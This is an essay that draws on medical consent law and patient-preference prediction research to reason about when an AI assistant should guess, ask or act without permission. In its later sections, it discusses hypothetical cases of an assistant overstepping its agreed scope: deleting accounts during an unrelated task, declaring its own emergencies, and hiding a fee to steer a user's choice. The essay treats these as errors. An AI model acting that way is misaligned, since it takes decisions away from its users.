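If relatives are right only about two-thirds of the time, a statistical rule might do as well. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a simple rule in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that the patient doesn't want it otherwise. It uses no information about the patient except their medical condition.

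A rule based on what most Americans want correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences in 78.5% of cases. Surrogates, who make decisions for patients who can't, were right in 78.4% of the same cases, so knowing the patient for years gave them no advantage over the rule. Both figures are higher than the 68% accuracy that earlier research found for surrogates, probably because the cases that the researchers could use were easier.

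In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, it would start with a large survey asking people what treatment they would want in various situations and recording their age, sex, religion, education, values and relevant experiences. A statistical model would then use the answers of people with similar characteristics to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

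Starke and colleagues built the first patient preference predictor to use machine learning, which they describe in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to predict whether each would want CPR if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

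The comparison with partners is useful because both predicted the same people's answers. The 70.6% is harder to interpret on its own, since the stroke study shows how high a score can be when most people agree. The test also covered only one decision in one country.

### Whether group statistics respect the individual

Shalowitz and colleagues give an example that makes many people uncomfortable. A 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia, and nobody knows whether he would want antibiotics. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse them in his condition, Shalowitz and colleagues would regard that as strong evidence that he would refuse too.

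Critics object that even an accurate prediction of this kind fails to respect him. He may have had his own reasons for wanting antibiotics, but the prediction is based on his ancestry and education and would be the same whatever those reasons were. They argue that respecting his autonomy means acting on values he actually held, so predicting his choice correctly from his demographic group isn't enough.

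Supporters reply that no one can ask the patient and someone has to decide. Relatives also rely on generalizations about people like him, and on their own preferences, and they are often wrong. A predictor could inform the family's decision without replacing it. People could also say in advance whether they want doctors to use one, so the use of group statistics would be their own choice.

Another reply is to use information about the individual. In 2024, Brian Earp and others proposed a *personalized patient preference predictor*, a language model trained further on material such as the patient's emails, health records, interviews and questionnaires. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) answers critics of the proposal and says that the team has not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

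Starke and Jox, who criticized the proposal before helping to build the Swiss predictor, argued that respect requires understanding the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that knowing whether a grandfather would want treatment helps even if nobody understands why he would or wouldn't. They add that the model could point to evidence, such as an old email in which the patient, writing to a man whose father could not communicate after a stroke, said he would never want to be kept alive in that state himself. Starke and Jox also warned that a personalized model might fall back on the views most common in its original training data, which Earp and colleagues regard as a technical problem that can be tested and fixed.

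The email example supports their case less than it seems to, because if the email exists, a search could find it and the family could read it themselves. The model's prediction matters most when no such statement exists, and then it has to rely more on indirect evidence and on what other people want.

People who would use a preference predictor seem to care about who makes the final decision. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using a predictor but wanted surrogates to control how the decision was made. Some worried that hospitals might use the predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions might be biased against minority groups.

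The strongest defence of these predictors is that nobody can ask the patient. An assistant can usually ask its user, so it needs another reason to rely on group statistics. It has one for small matters, because asking about every detail would be a nuisance. But when the user cares about the decision, the critics' objection is stronger than it is in intensive care.

### What an assistant can learn about one person

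An assistant can estimate a user's preferences from the current conversation, stored memories of earlier ones, and cues to the user's identity. A direct statement, such as "I don't eat meat", is usually the most useful evidence. Past choices are less clear, since someone who has always booked cheap hotels may like them or may have been unable to afford better ones. Critics of the personalized predictor similarly argue that social media can mislead, because people often show a version of their lives they want others to see. A history of requests to an assistant can also mislead, because it mixes the user's tastes with those of their employer, their children and anyone they have bought a present for.

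Language models do not always make good use of the evidence they have. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng and colleagues) gave GPT-4 examples of choices between treatments and had it predict further choices. GPT-4 was right about 70% of the time in the main experiments. In a separate test, its accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off. A later paper, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues), points out that the 70% came from data in which preferences were much alike, so it is unclear how well a model would predict the choices of people who differ from one another.

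*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested this more directly, using moral judgements about which patient should receive a donated kidney. Giving language models 20 of a person's decisions hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information to predict the individual, but the language models didn't use it effectively. An assistant with a long record of a user's choices may likewise respond as it would to anyone else.

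An assistant can use identity cues correctly and still treat people badly. Suppose that 10% of all users want a vegetarian restaurant, but 30% of users with a certain kind of surname do. The surname triples the probability, yet an assistant that booked a vegetarian restaurant for everyone with such a surname would be wrong for 70% of them. If it ignored the surname and booked other restaurants, it would be wrong for 30% of them. The assistant would do better to pick a restaurant that suits people with either preference, or to ask everyone about dietary needs.

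A reliable correlation can also be a poor guide to what people want if it is partly caused by something other than their preferences. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of cultural differences and historical mistrust. A model trained on these orders could wrongly predict that a patient who distrusts hospitals wants to be resuscitated. Medical records also often leave out the preferences of marginalized patients, so there would be less information to correct such errors.

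### When guessing suits the majority

A rule that compares average losses can hide which users bear them. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model of an assistant and a user who has *n* preferences, each with two possible values. For example, a tourist might prefer the expensive or the cheap version of each activity on a trip.

Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes. A share α belong to the first group, and the rest to the second. Each preference then has a probability *r* of differing from the group's usual taste, so someone on a tight budget may still want one expensive dinner. The assistant knows α and *r* but not which group the user is in. It can ask about *k* individual preferences before guessing the others. If it guesses *B* of them wrong, the user's utility is

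*U* = *n* − *k* − *B*.

Asking a question therefore reduces utility as much as one wrong guess. To maximize average utility, the assistant should use the answers to work out which group the user is probably in, then fill in the remaining preferences with that group's usual tastes.

Suppose 100 tourists have six preferences each. Ninety want the expensive version of everything and ten want the cheap version, with no exceptions (*r* = 0). If the assistant asks nothing, it should plan an expensive trip for everyone. It would guess 90% of the 600 preferences correctly, but all 60 mistakes would fall on the same ten people, who would get nothing they wanted. Asking each tourist one question would reveal their group and prevent every mistake.

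| Utility | No questions | One question |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 90 majority users | 6 | 5 |
| Each of the 10 minority users | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 5.4 | 5 |

An assistant that maximizes average utility should not ask, because asking would slightly lower utility for 90 people and greatly raise it for only ten. If the trip involved 30 preferences, average utility would be 27 without a question and 29 with one, so the assistant should ask. Park and colleagues likewise find that, with a 90% majority and few preferences, asking nothing is best however much people vary within the groups. With many preferences, one question is sometimes worthwhile.

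The result changes if an unequal outcome counts as worse. Park and colleagues use a standard measure of welfare, the average of *U*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), in which a larger γ gives more weight to people who are badly off. At γ = 0, it is average utility. At γ = 0.5, it ranks the options by the average square root of utility. For the 100 tourists, that average is about 2.20 without a question and 2.24 with one, so even this moderate concern about inequality is enough to justify asking.

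Greater concern about inequality between users does not always justify asking more questions. If tastes vary within each group, any combination of preferences is possible, and some user may dislike every guess the assistant makes. That user's utility is zero however many questions the assistant has asked, so in this model questions don't help if only the worst-off user matters. The assistant may do better to hedge, for example by planning a mix of expensive and cheap activities.

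Park and colleagues also tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and the rest as disliked. Each question reduced utility by 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility. With γ = 5 it was best to ask about nine kinds, and with γ = 10, all ten.

For average utility, asking questions became worthwhile only when there were at least three. Methods like REVOIR that plan one question ahead may therefore never ask a first question that is worthwhile only because of the questions that follow it.

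The model leaves out the possibility that users will volunteer an unusual preference in their first message, which could protect some of the minority. A vegetarian who has often been served unsuitable meals probably will. The people most at risk are those who don't know that their preferences are unusual, such as a first-time visitor who doesn't know that the standard itinerary is expensive. The model also depends on the assumptions that the assistant knows how common each preference is and that everyone finds questions equally burdensome. An assistant that underestimates the size of the minority will ask even less often than it should under the model.

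### Preferences that change

Memory could spare people with unusual preferences from explaining them every time, as long as what the assistant remembers is still true. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed the same over time and as their health changed, while about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. Such changes limit the accuracy of any prediction based on old information, whether a spouse or a computer makes it.

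People also revise their preferences when they consider a specific case. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people used five scenarios to train an AI agent to make care decisions on their behalf. Nine changed at least one stated preference along the way. After the fourth scenario, one participant cut two ratings, for trade-offs involving pain and cost, from 5 to 1, explaining that CPR would be a burden that merely prolonged life. These people seem to have discovered what they wanted as the details became clearer. A preference recorded in general terms can therefore be a poor guide to a particular decision even if the person hasn't changed their mind.

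The main difficulty for an assistant with a memory is telling whether a user's preference has really changed. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant that has recorded a user's liking for detailed technical explanations. Six weeks later, the user says they want short summaries with no code. If the user has moved into management, the assistant should replace the old preference. If they want brevity only in certain meetings, it should limit the old preference to other settings, and if they were being sarcastic after a long answer, it should leave the old preference unchanged.

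Hossain and colleagues compared ways of handling changes in preference in simulated conversations. They measured how often each method followed a real change, and how often it wrongly stored one because of sarcasm, a typo or weak evidence.

| Method | Followed real changes | Stored false changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed summary of the user | 62.8% | 25.4% |
| Full conversation history | 73.4% | 31.5% |
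| Retrieval favouring recent messages | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% |

The three simpler methods each reduce one kind of mistake but make more of the other. A fixed summary misses more than a third of real changes in preference, while favouring recent messages catches most of them but also treats many passing remarks as lasting preferences.

CAPTURE, the researchers' own system, does better partly because its confidence in different kinds of preference decays at different rates. At the basic rates, if nothing confirms a preference, confidence in it halves in about ten weeks for a stable value, a week for a preference tied to a particular project or setting, and about a day and a half for a passing goal. One remark is not enough to overwrite a stable value. If the system's uncertainty about what to do with new information passes a threshold, it asks the user. The researchers set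 the threshold so that the system would ask at most once in twelve interactions.

These figures come from test conversations that the researchers generated, and CAPTURE was trained on similar ones, so its lead may be smaller with real users. The simpler methods did not have that advantage, but CAPTURE still did slightly better when compared with equally trained competitors. Even CAPTURE missed about one real change in six. An assistant can reduce the harm from such errors by stating its assumption when it relies on a remembered preference, as in "I've kept this short, as you asked in March".

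## What informed-consent law allows without asking

Accurately predicting what someone wants is not the same as having their permission. Courts have distinguished the two for more than a century in disputes over medical treatment, and have had to decide when a doctor may go ahead without asking. In most English-speaking countries, if a patient is able to decide, a doctor must explain what matters to the decision and get the patient's permission before treating them. A doctor who treats without permission commits *battery*, the legal wrong of touching someone without their consent, even if the treatment is skilful and helps. A doctor who has permission but did not disclose an important risk is normally liable for *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care.

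The best-known statement of the duty to get permission comes from the New York Court of Appeals' *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (1914). Mary Schloendorff entered the hospital in 1908 with a stomach complaint, and doctors found a lump that they said they could identify only by examining her under ether. By her account, she agreed to the examination but told three members of staff that there must be no operation. A surgeon removed a tumour while she was unconscious. She then developed gangrene and lost some of her fingers. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that any mentally competent adult may decide "what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent therefore commits an assault, except in an emergency where the patient is unconscious and the operation cannot wait.

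Schloendorff nevertheless lost, because she had sued only the hospital and the court held that the surgeons were not its servants. The doctors and many of the nurses also denied her story, which the court accepted only for the purpose of deciding the appeal. Chervenak and colleagues argue in *Surgery without consent or miscommunication* that the surgeons failed to communicate properly with each other and with their patient. If so, perhaps nobody chose to override her, and her refusal never reached the person operating. The same could happen when one AI system hands a task to another and leaves out a user's instruction not to do something.

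### What a doctor has to disclose

In 1959, Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk with back pain, had spinal surgery. His surgeon, William Spence, did not mention that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked by telephone whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches nine years later. Spence testified that telling patients about the risk was bad practice because it might deter them from surgery they needed.

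Most American courts then used a *professional-practice test*, which required doctors to disclose whatever doctors customarily disclosed. English courts used the similar *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 case, under which a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the practice. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), Judge Robinson rejected the American version. He doubted that any real custom existed and suspected that doctors called as witnesses would just describe what they themselves would do. The deeper objection was that the test let doctors decide how much their patients were entitled to know.

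Robinson instead adopted the *material-risk test*. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position, as far as the doctor knows or should know that position, would probably consider it significant when deciding. Robinson considered requiring doctors to disclose whatever the individual patient would find significant, but thought this unfair to doctors, who would have to second-guess each patient. Doctors also need not mention dangers that most people know about, such as infection after surgery.

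The two duties lead to different results when the patient would have agreed anyway. Under Robinson's rule, a patient who was not told of a risk can win only if the risk came about and a prudent person who knew of it would have refused the treatment. The patient therefore gets no compensation if disclosure would not have changed the decision, just as an answer that would not change an assistant's action has no value of information. Battery is different because the wrong is acting without permission, whatever the patient would have said. The extra penalty *k* for acting without permission likewise applies even when the assistant's guess is right.

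The UK Supreme Court adopted a version of the material-risk test in 2015, in the case of Nadine Montgomery. She had diabetes, was just over five feet tall, and was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers had a 9% to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. The risk of serious injury to the baby was much lower, at about 1 in 500 for nerve damage affecting the arm and less than 1 in 1,000 for cerebral palsy or death. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not tell her about these risks. During the birth, the baby's shoulders got stuck and he went 12 minutes with little or no oxygen. He has cerebral palsy.

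McLellan correctly predicted what her patient would want, and for that reason did not mention the risk. She testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean section if she had known of the risk, as would any diabetic patient, and that this would not be in the mothers' interests. The court used this testimony to conclude that disclosure would have prevented the injury.

Kerr and Reed (2015), in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. They took the second part from an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye. A small risk of losing sight in the other mattered far more to her than it would to most people, so no percentage can determine whether a risk is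 material.

The second part of the test also changes what counts as asking. Montgomery had repeatedly said she was worried about the baby's size, but the Scottish courts held that this did not oblige McLellan to explain the risks, because Montgomery had not asked about specific ones. A patient who doesn't know that shoulder dystocia exists can hardly ask about it by name, and Kerr and Reed thought expressions of concern were plainly relevant.

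Kerr and Reed admitted that their rule had drawbacks. Consultations are short, doctors might practise defensively, and the outcome of lawsuits would be harder to predict. They replied that official guidance to doctors had long required much the same, that patients who accept a risk knowingly may be less inclined to sue, and that some unpredictability is tolerable if it protects patients from risks they would have avoided. Their reply about time is the weakest, because requiring doctors to have a conversation doesn't give them more time for it.

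### Who decides which options to mention

A patient needs to know the alternatives as well as the risks, but someone has to decide which alternatives are worth mentioning. The UK Supreme Court case *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) concerned a man who had gone into hospital twice with chest pains. The cardiologist did not discuss anti-inflammatory drugs with him because, in her professional judgement, they were not appropriate. He later died, and his family argued that she should have told him about the drugs and let him choose.

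The court held that the professional-practice test determines which treatments are reasonable alternatives. Doctors must tell patients about all reasonable options, but not all possible ones (Benyounes, 2023). Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) stresses that the test does not let doctors describe only the treatment they prefer. The judges gave the example of a doctor who can think of ten possible treatments and, with the support of a responsible body of medical opinion, considers four of them reasonable. She must tell the patient about all four, including the three she would not recommend, but may leave out the other six.

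One objection is that this brings back part of what *Montgomery* removed. A patient who would have wanted the fifth treatment never hears of it, though a different doctor might have offered it. But if doctors had to mention every possible treatment, they would spend the consultation on options they think are wrong, and patients would find it harder to see the ones that matter. The court's compromise works best when experts can rule out an option on medical grounds. It is less convincing when a treatment is called "unreasonable" because its benefit is small, since some patients care about small benefits.

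### The four exceptions

In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal set out the conditions for treating someone without consent in an emergency, quoting an American textbook. The patient must be unable to decide, with nobody available who has legal authority to decide for them. Waiting for consent must risk death or serious injury. It must also be true that a reasonable person would consent in the circumstances, and that this patient probably would too. Robinson adds that the harm from not treating must outweigh the harm from treating, and that the doctor should try to get a relative's consent if there is time.

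*Malette* was about a patient who would not have consented. Georgette Malette arrived at a hospital unconscious and bleeding heavily after a car crash. A nurse found a signed card in her purse saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood transfusions under any circumstances. The doctor, David Shulman, gave her blood anyway. He did not know whether she had changed her beliefs since signing the card, whether her family had pressed her to sign it, or whether she would have changed her mind if she had known she might die. The trial judge found that the transfusions may well have saved her life, but awarded her $20,000 for battery. The appeal court upheld the award.

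Shulman's doubts apply to any stored preference, including those in an assistant's memory. The court found no evidence that any of them was true of Malette, and it treated a clear refusal as still in force unless something suggested otherwise. This is a sensible rule for prohibitions, because a user can lift an outdated ban such as "never email my clients directly" but can't take back an email the assistant sent after wrongly deciding that the ban had lapsed.

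*Incapacity* can last much longer than an emergency, so it needs a rule for everyday decisions. In England and Wales, that rule comes from the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which presumes that adults can decide for themselves. An unwise decision does not prove that they can't. People lack capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it, or communicate a choice. Before treating someone as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help them do so.

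A person who decides for a patient can use *substituted judgement*, choosing what the patient would have chosen, or can choose what is in the patient's *best interests*. Many American states give priority to substituted judgement when there is enough evidence of the patient's wishes. In a case about whether doctors could lawfully sterilise a woman who was unable to consent, five English judges held instead that doctors may do what is in the best interests of a patient who lacks capacity (Bridge, 1989). The Mental Capacity Act keeps that standard but defines it broadly. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, consult family and carers where practicable, and consider whether the person might regain capacity and whether a less restrictive option would do.

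Suppose a lifelong vegetarian with advanced dementia keeps reaching for the sausages on other people's plates. Substituted judgement, at least in its usual form, would rule out the sausages, because he would have refused them when he could still decide. Under the Act, his carers have to weigh both his old convictions and his present enjoyment. This makes best interests more flexible but gives the decision-maker more room to prefer their own view. Substituted judgement allows less room in principle, but surrogates guess patients' wishes correctly only about two-thirds of the time and may follow their own views without noticing.

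The Act also lets adults refuse treatment in advance. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, be witnessed, and state that it applies even if the person's life is at risk. Malette's card had no witness or date, so it would not have bound Shulman under these rules, though it would still have been strong evidence of her wishes. These requirements make it less likely that a doctor will let someone die because of a refusal they did not mean, but some genuine refusals will not be binding because of mistakes in the paperwork.

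*Waiver* means that a doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who makes it clear that she would rather not, according to Kerr and Reed. The doctor may have to judge whether the patient really means this, but that takes no medical expertise. The patient still has to agree to the treatment itself.

The last exception is *therapeutic privilege*, which lets a doctor withhold information when disclosing it would harm the patient. Robinson would allow it when disclosure would make a patient too distraught to decide rationally, complicate the treatment or cause psychological damage. Kerr and Reed require the doctor to reasonably consider that disclosure would be "seriously detrimental to the patient's health". Neither decision lets a doctor withhold information because the patient might refuse a treatment that the doctor thinks best, although doctors would be most tempted to use the exception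 this way. If the risk of refusal were enough, the exception would cover every case in which the information mattered to the patient's decision.

### Extra work discovered halfway through

The exceptions are hardest to apply when a surgeon, partway through the procedure a patient agreed to, finds a reason to do another. The Supreme Court of Canada mentions two Canadian cases of this kind in a passage about treatment that goes beyond what the patient agreed to. Gower (2008) quotes the passage in *M.S.Z. v. Dr. M*, a later dispute over a sterilisation.

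In *Marshall v Curry* (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia found that the patient's testicle was diseased. He removed it, believing that the repair would otherwise fail and that leaving it would endanger the patient's health and possibly his life. The patient sued and lost. The Nova Scotia court accepted that the surgeon could not have foreseen the problem and that it would have been unreasonable to put off the removal.

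*Murray v McMurchy* (1949) had the opposite result. During a caesarean section, a doctor found fibroid tumours in the patient's uterus and tied her fallopian tubes because he thought another pregnancy might be dangerous. Ruchi explains in *Murray v McMurchy* that the tumours posed no immediate danger, so the decision belonged to the patient. Her husband had signed a general consent form, but it did not cover sterilisation. The court awarded her $3,000 but no punitive damages, because the doctor had meant well.

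Both surgeons had an unconscious patient, a real medical finding and good intentions, but McMurchy's patient could have woken up, heard about the tumours and decided for herself before she was in any danger. Tying her tubes while she was already on the table was more convenient and would have spared her a second operation if she had agreed to the procedure, but the court did not consider these reasons enough to go ahead without her consent.

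American courts have set different limits on what a surgeon may do without asking. A rule quoted in *Chambers v. Nottebaum* lets surgeons deal with unexpected conditions only if immediate action is necessary to protect the patient's life or health and getting consent first is impracticable. LexPlug's *Kennedy v. Parrott* describes a looser rule from North Carolina, where a surgeon removing an appendix found cysts on the patient's ovaries. The court read consent to major internal surgery as permission to treat any disease near the incision if sound professional judgement called for it. But in 1930 a Michigan court held a surgeon liable for taking a little skin from a patient's thigh without consent, even though the surgeon used it to repair the finger he had agreed to operate on.

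An AI assistant can face a similar choice. Suppose a shop owner asks it to update the prices on the shop's website overnight. While doing so, it discovers that a stranger is using a faulty page to download customers' records, and it also notices several thousand unused customer accounts. Stopping the theft can't wait until morning, so if the owner doesn't answer a message, the *Marshall* approach would support taking the faulty page offline and telling the owner straight away. Deleting the old accounts is like tying the tubes. It may be a good idea, and doing it now would be quicker, but waiting for the owner to decide in the morning would do no harm.

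The emergency exception requires a threat of serious harm as well as urgency. A cheap fare that expires while the user is asleep is urgent, but losing a $200 saving is far less serious than a patient's death. Urgency is also easy to fake, and "act within the hour" is a standard line in fraudulent emails. An assistant should therefore look for evidence of the emergency from someone other than the person demanding action.

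The emergency exception should be narrower for assistants than for surgeons, because an assistant can usually message the user, pause and resume later with little lost. A surgeon cannot wake the patient to ask a question, and stopping may mean a second anaesthetic. Even when the user can't be reached, the assistant can often take a temporary step, such as hiding the page, and leave the permanent repair for later.

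OpenAI's rule that an assistant must stay within the agreed scope of autonomy is stricter than the emergency exception. Taken literally, it would not let the assistant hide the faulty page unless the original agreement covered it. This strictness has some merit, because an assistant that can declare its own emergencies can easily get around any limit. A simple solution is to agree on emergency steps at the start, such as "if you find a security problem and can't reach me, take the page down but don't delete anything".

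### Whether "they would have agreed" justifies acting

Courts often explain the emergency exception by saying that the patient would have consented. Philosophers call this *hypothetical consent* and disagree about whether it can justify anything. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He was criticizing John Rawls, who had based principles of justice on what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society.

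Dworkin gives the example of a man who owns a painting without knowing its value. On Monday he would have sold it for $100 if anyone had asked, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody can fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. The reasons that would have led someone to agree may be good reasons for acting, but the hypothetical agreement adds nothing to them.

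Judges have come close to this view. In *Marshall v Curry*, the court called implied consent a fiction and said instead that a surgeon has a duty to act in a great emergency. The Ontario court in *Malette* also thought it more accurate to say that necessity gives doctors a privilege to act. But it added that the law sets consent aside on the assumption that the patient, "as a reasonable person", would want help. So the justification still includes a prediction about what patients want, even though nobody pretends that the patient has agreed.

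In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), the philosopher David Enoch defends a limited role for hypothetical consent by distinguishing two meanings of autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the final say over a matter, and *non-alienation* is having what happens to you fit your own deep commitments. Predicting what people would choose does not give them the final say, so it does nothing for sovereignty. But if doctors treat an unconscious patient as she would have wanted, her treatment is less alien to her than if they had ignored her values.

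Enoch's distinction explains why it matters what an unconscious patient would have wanted, even though she never gets to decide. A blood transfusion would have been wrong for Malette in a way it would not be for most people, even if she had lost her card. The distinction also suggests why a correct guess can still leave someone with a complaint. A shopper whose assistant pays a deposit without permission may get an outcome that fits their values, but they have lost the final say over their money.

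Neither argument explains how to find out what someone would have said. The answer can depend on whether we imagine asking before or after explaining the risks, and on how tired the person is. A guess based on what a reasonable person would say may also be wrong for the individual, as it would have been for Malette. For some people, having the final say is itself one of their deepest values, so even a good guess made without asking goes against their values as well as their sovereignty.

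Enoch's view seems more useful for assistants. Many people want the final say over their money, their messages and their bodies, but few want it over which of two nearly identical envelopes an assistant orders, so a good guess about the envelopes gives them most of what they care about. The same disagreement underlies the debate over presumed consent to organ donation, which treats silence as agreement.

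### What a signature proves

A signed consent form does not always mean that the patient gave informed consent. Canterbury's mother signed one when she reached the hospital, after the operation was over. Even patients who sign in time often don't know what they have agreed to. In *Informed Consent — Why Are Its Goals Imperfectly Realized?* (1980), Barrie Cassileth and colleagues questioned 200 cancer patients within a day of their signing forms for chemotherapy, radiotherapy or surgery. Only 60% understood the purpose and nature of the treatment, 55% could name a major risk, and 40% said they had read the form carefully.

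These figures may overstate the problem a little, because someone can understand a risk, weigh it and forget its name by the next day. But patients who can't say what the treatment is for probably didn't make much of a decision about it.

One response is to explain things better. Kerr and Reed require doctors to have a dialogue that the patient can understand, and say that "bombarding the patient with technical information" or routinely demanding a signature does not fulfil the doctor's duty. In *Interventions to Improve Research Participants' Understanding in Informed Consent for Research* (2004), James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed attempts to improve understanding among people joining medical research. More time talking one-to-one with staff seemed to help most, while videos and better forms had mixed results. This suggests that the form is partly to blame for poor understanding,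 though the conversations that work are also the most expensive remedy.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that compulsory disclosure fails in medicine, lending and online contracts because people face too many disclosures to study and many would rather not decide at all. This is a strong argument against long forms about small matters, but a weaker one against a single sentence such as "one in ten women in your position has this complication", which Montgomery would have understood immediately.

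### What carries over to assistants

The duty to get permission applies only partly to an AI assistant, because most of its work is easier to undo than surgery. The duty does apply to actions that use something the user has not already made available to the assistant, such as a bank account, a reputation with colleagues or the only copy of a file. As in the Michigan finger case, permission to complete a task does not extend to everything that would help complete it.

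In medicine, telling a patient afterwards does not make up for failing to get permission first. An AI assistant can act first and tell the user afterwards when the user can easily reverse the action. A note saying "I moved the meeting to 3 p.m., and you can move it back" is usually fine if nobody has already travelled to attend the meeting.

The material-risk test applies to AI assistants almost unchanged. Before the user approves a booking, the assistant should mention anything a reasonable person would care about, such as a large cancellation fee. It should also mention anything this particular user would care about, if the conversation or its memory makes that clear. If a user has said they are nervous about a connection, the assistant should tell them that it leaves only 35 minutes to change planes, even if they never asked about the layover. An assistant that can search months of conversation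 should know more about the user than a doctor knows about a patient they see once a fortnight, so the second part of the test requires more of it.

Users can also waive being asked, as patients can, and assistants can rely on waivers far more freely than doctors. "You choose, I don't care" is enough instruction for picking a hotel near an airport. But a waiver about details should not count as permission to spend more than the user agreed to, just as a patient who doesn't want to hear about risks has not agreed to whatever operation the surgeon chooses.

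Incapacity and therapeutic privilege rarely apply to ordinary assistance. A user who is asleep, busy or slow to reply has not lost the ability to decide, so the assistant has no reason to act as a surrogate. It also should not hide a fee because seeing it might lead the user to cancel a trip the assistant considers good for them. That would repeat McLellan's mistake of treating a prediction of someone's choice as a reason to prevent that choice.

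*McCulloch* is harder to apply to AI assistants. Like a doctor, an assistant has to cut a long list of options down to a few, since few users want to hear about all 200 restaurants in a city. But a doctor's shortlist has to satisfy a responsible body of medical opinion, which other doctors can describe in court. Assistants have no comparable profession to say which restaurants, flights or pension funds it was reasonable to leave out, and the company that builds the assistant may earn money from some of the options. Until something replaces that outside check, an assistant has more reason than a doctor to explain how it made the shortlist and to show the other options to anyone who asks.

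## What patients gain and lose when they are asked

The law requires doctors to disclose risks and reasonable alternatives because the decision belongs to the patient, whether or not disclosure leaves the patient better off. Medicine also has a procedure for involving patients, called *shared decision-making*. The doctor contributes knowledge of the treatments, the patient contributes knowledge of their own life and priorities, and they decide together. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure in hundreds of trials, so there is good evidence on some of what people gain from being asked.

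### The three-talk model

The best-known short model of shared decision making began in *Shared Decision Making* (2012) as three steps called choice talk, option talk and decision talk. Elwyn, Durand and colleagues revised it in *A three-talk model for shared decision making* (2017) after consulting researchers and doctors. The model could apply, for example, to a woman with a badly worn knee who could have it replaced or carry on with exercise and painkillers.

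In *team talk*, the doctor tells her there is a choice, offers to help her make it, and asks about her goals. She might say that she wants to keep looking after her grandchildren. In *option talk*, the doctor compares the alternatives, including their harms and how likely those harms are. In *decision talk*, the doctor asks what matters most to her in this decision and helps her choose accordingly. If she would rather put up with another year of pain than spend this summer recovering, she may postpone the operation. The conversation can go back and forth between these steps or continue over several visits.

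Elwyn and his colleagues distinguish a patient's initial preference from an informed one. The woman may arrive wanting surgery because a neighbour did well, and change her mind when she hears about the recovery. A doctor who asks what she wants before describing the options will hear only the initial preference. An assistant that asks "Do you want the flexible fare?" will also hear only an initial preference if it doesn't say that the fare costs $80 more and what the extra money buys. In the cost rule, explaining the options raises *q*, the probability that the assistant does the right thing after hearing the answer. It also raises *c*, because the user has more to read.

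The procedure is meant for preference-sensitive decisions, such as how to treat early prostate cancer. Antibiotics are the right treatment for bacterial meningitis whatever the patient's goals, so a long talk about goals would only cause delay. But doctors can disagree about which decisions are preference-sensitive. Elwyn and colleagues note that how common these decisions seem depends partly on how much people value individual preferences. A doctor who thinks only survival matters, for example, will find very few.

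The consultation behind the model mostly measured whether professionals liked it. Of 316 doctors surveyed, 67% found it easy to understand and 59% thought it could help in practice. Only seven of the 153 people who completed an earlier survey described themselves as patients. Patients interviewed for *Participative development and evaluation of a communication skills–training program for oncologists* thought the three steps would keep doctors from forgetting things but might disturb the flow of the conversation.

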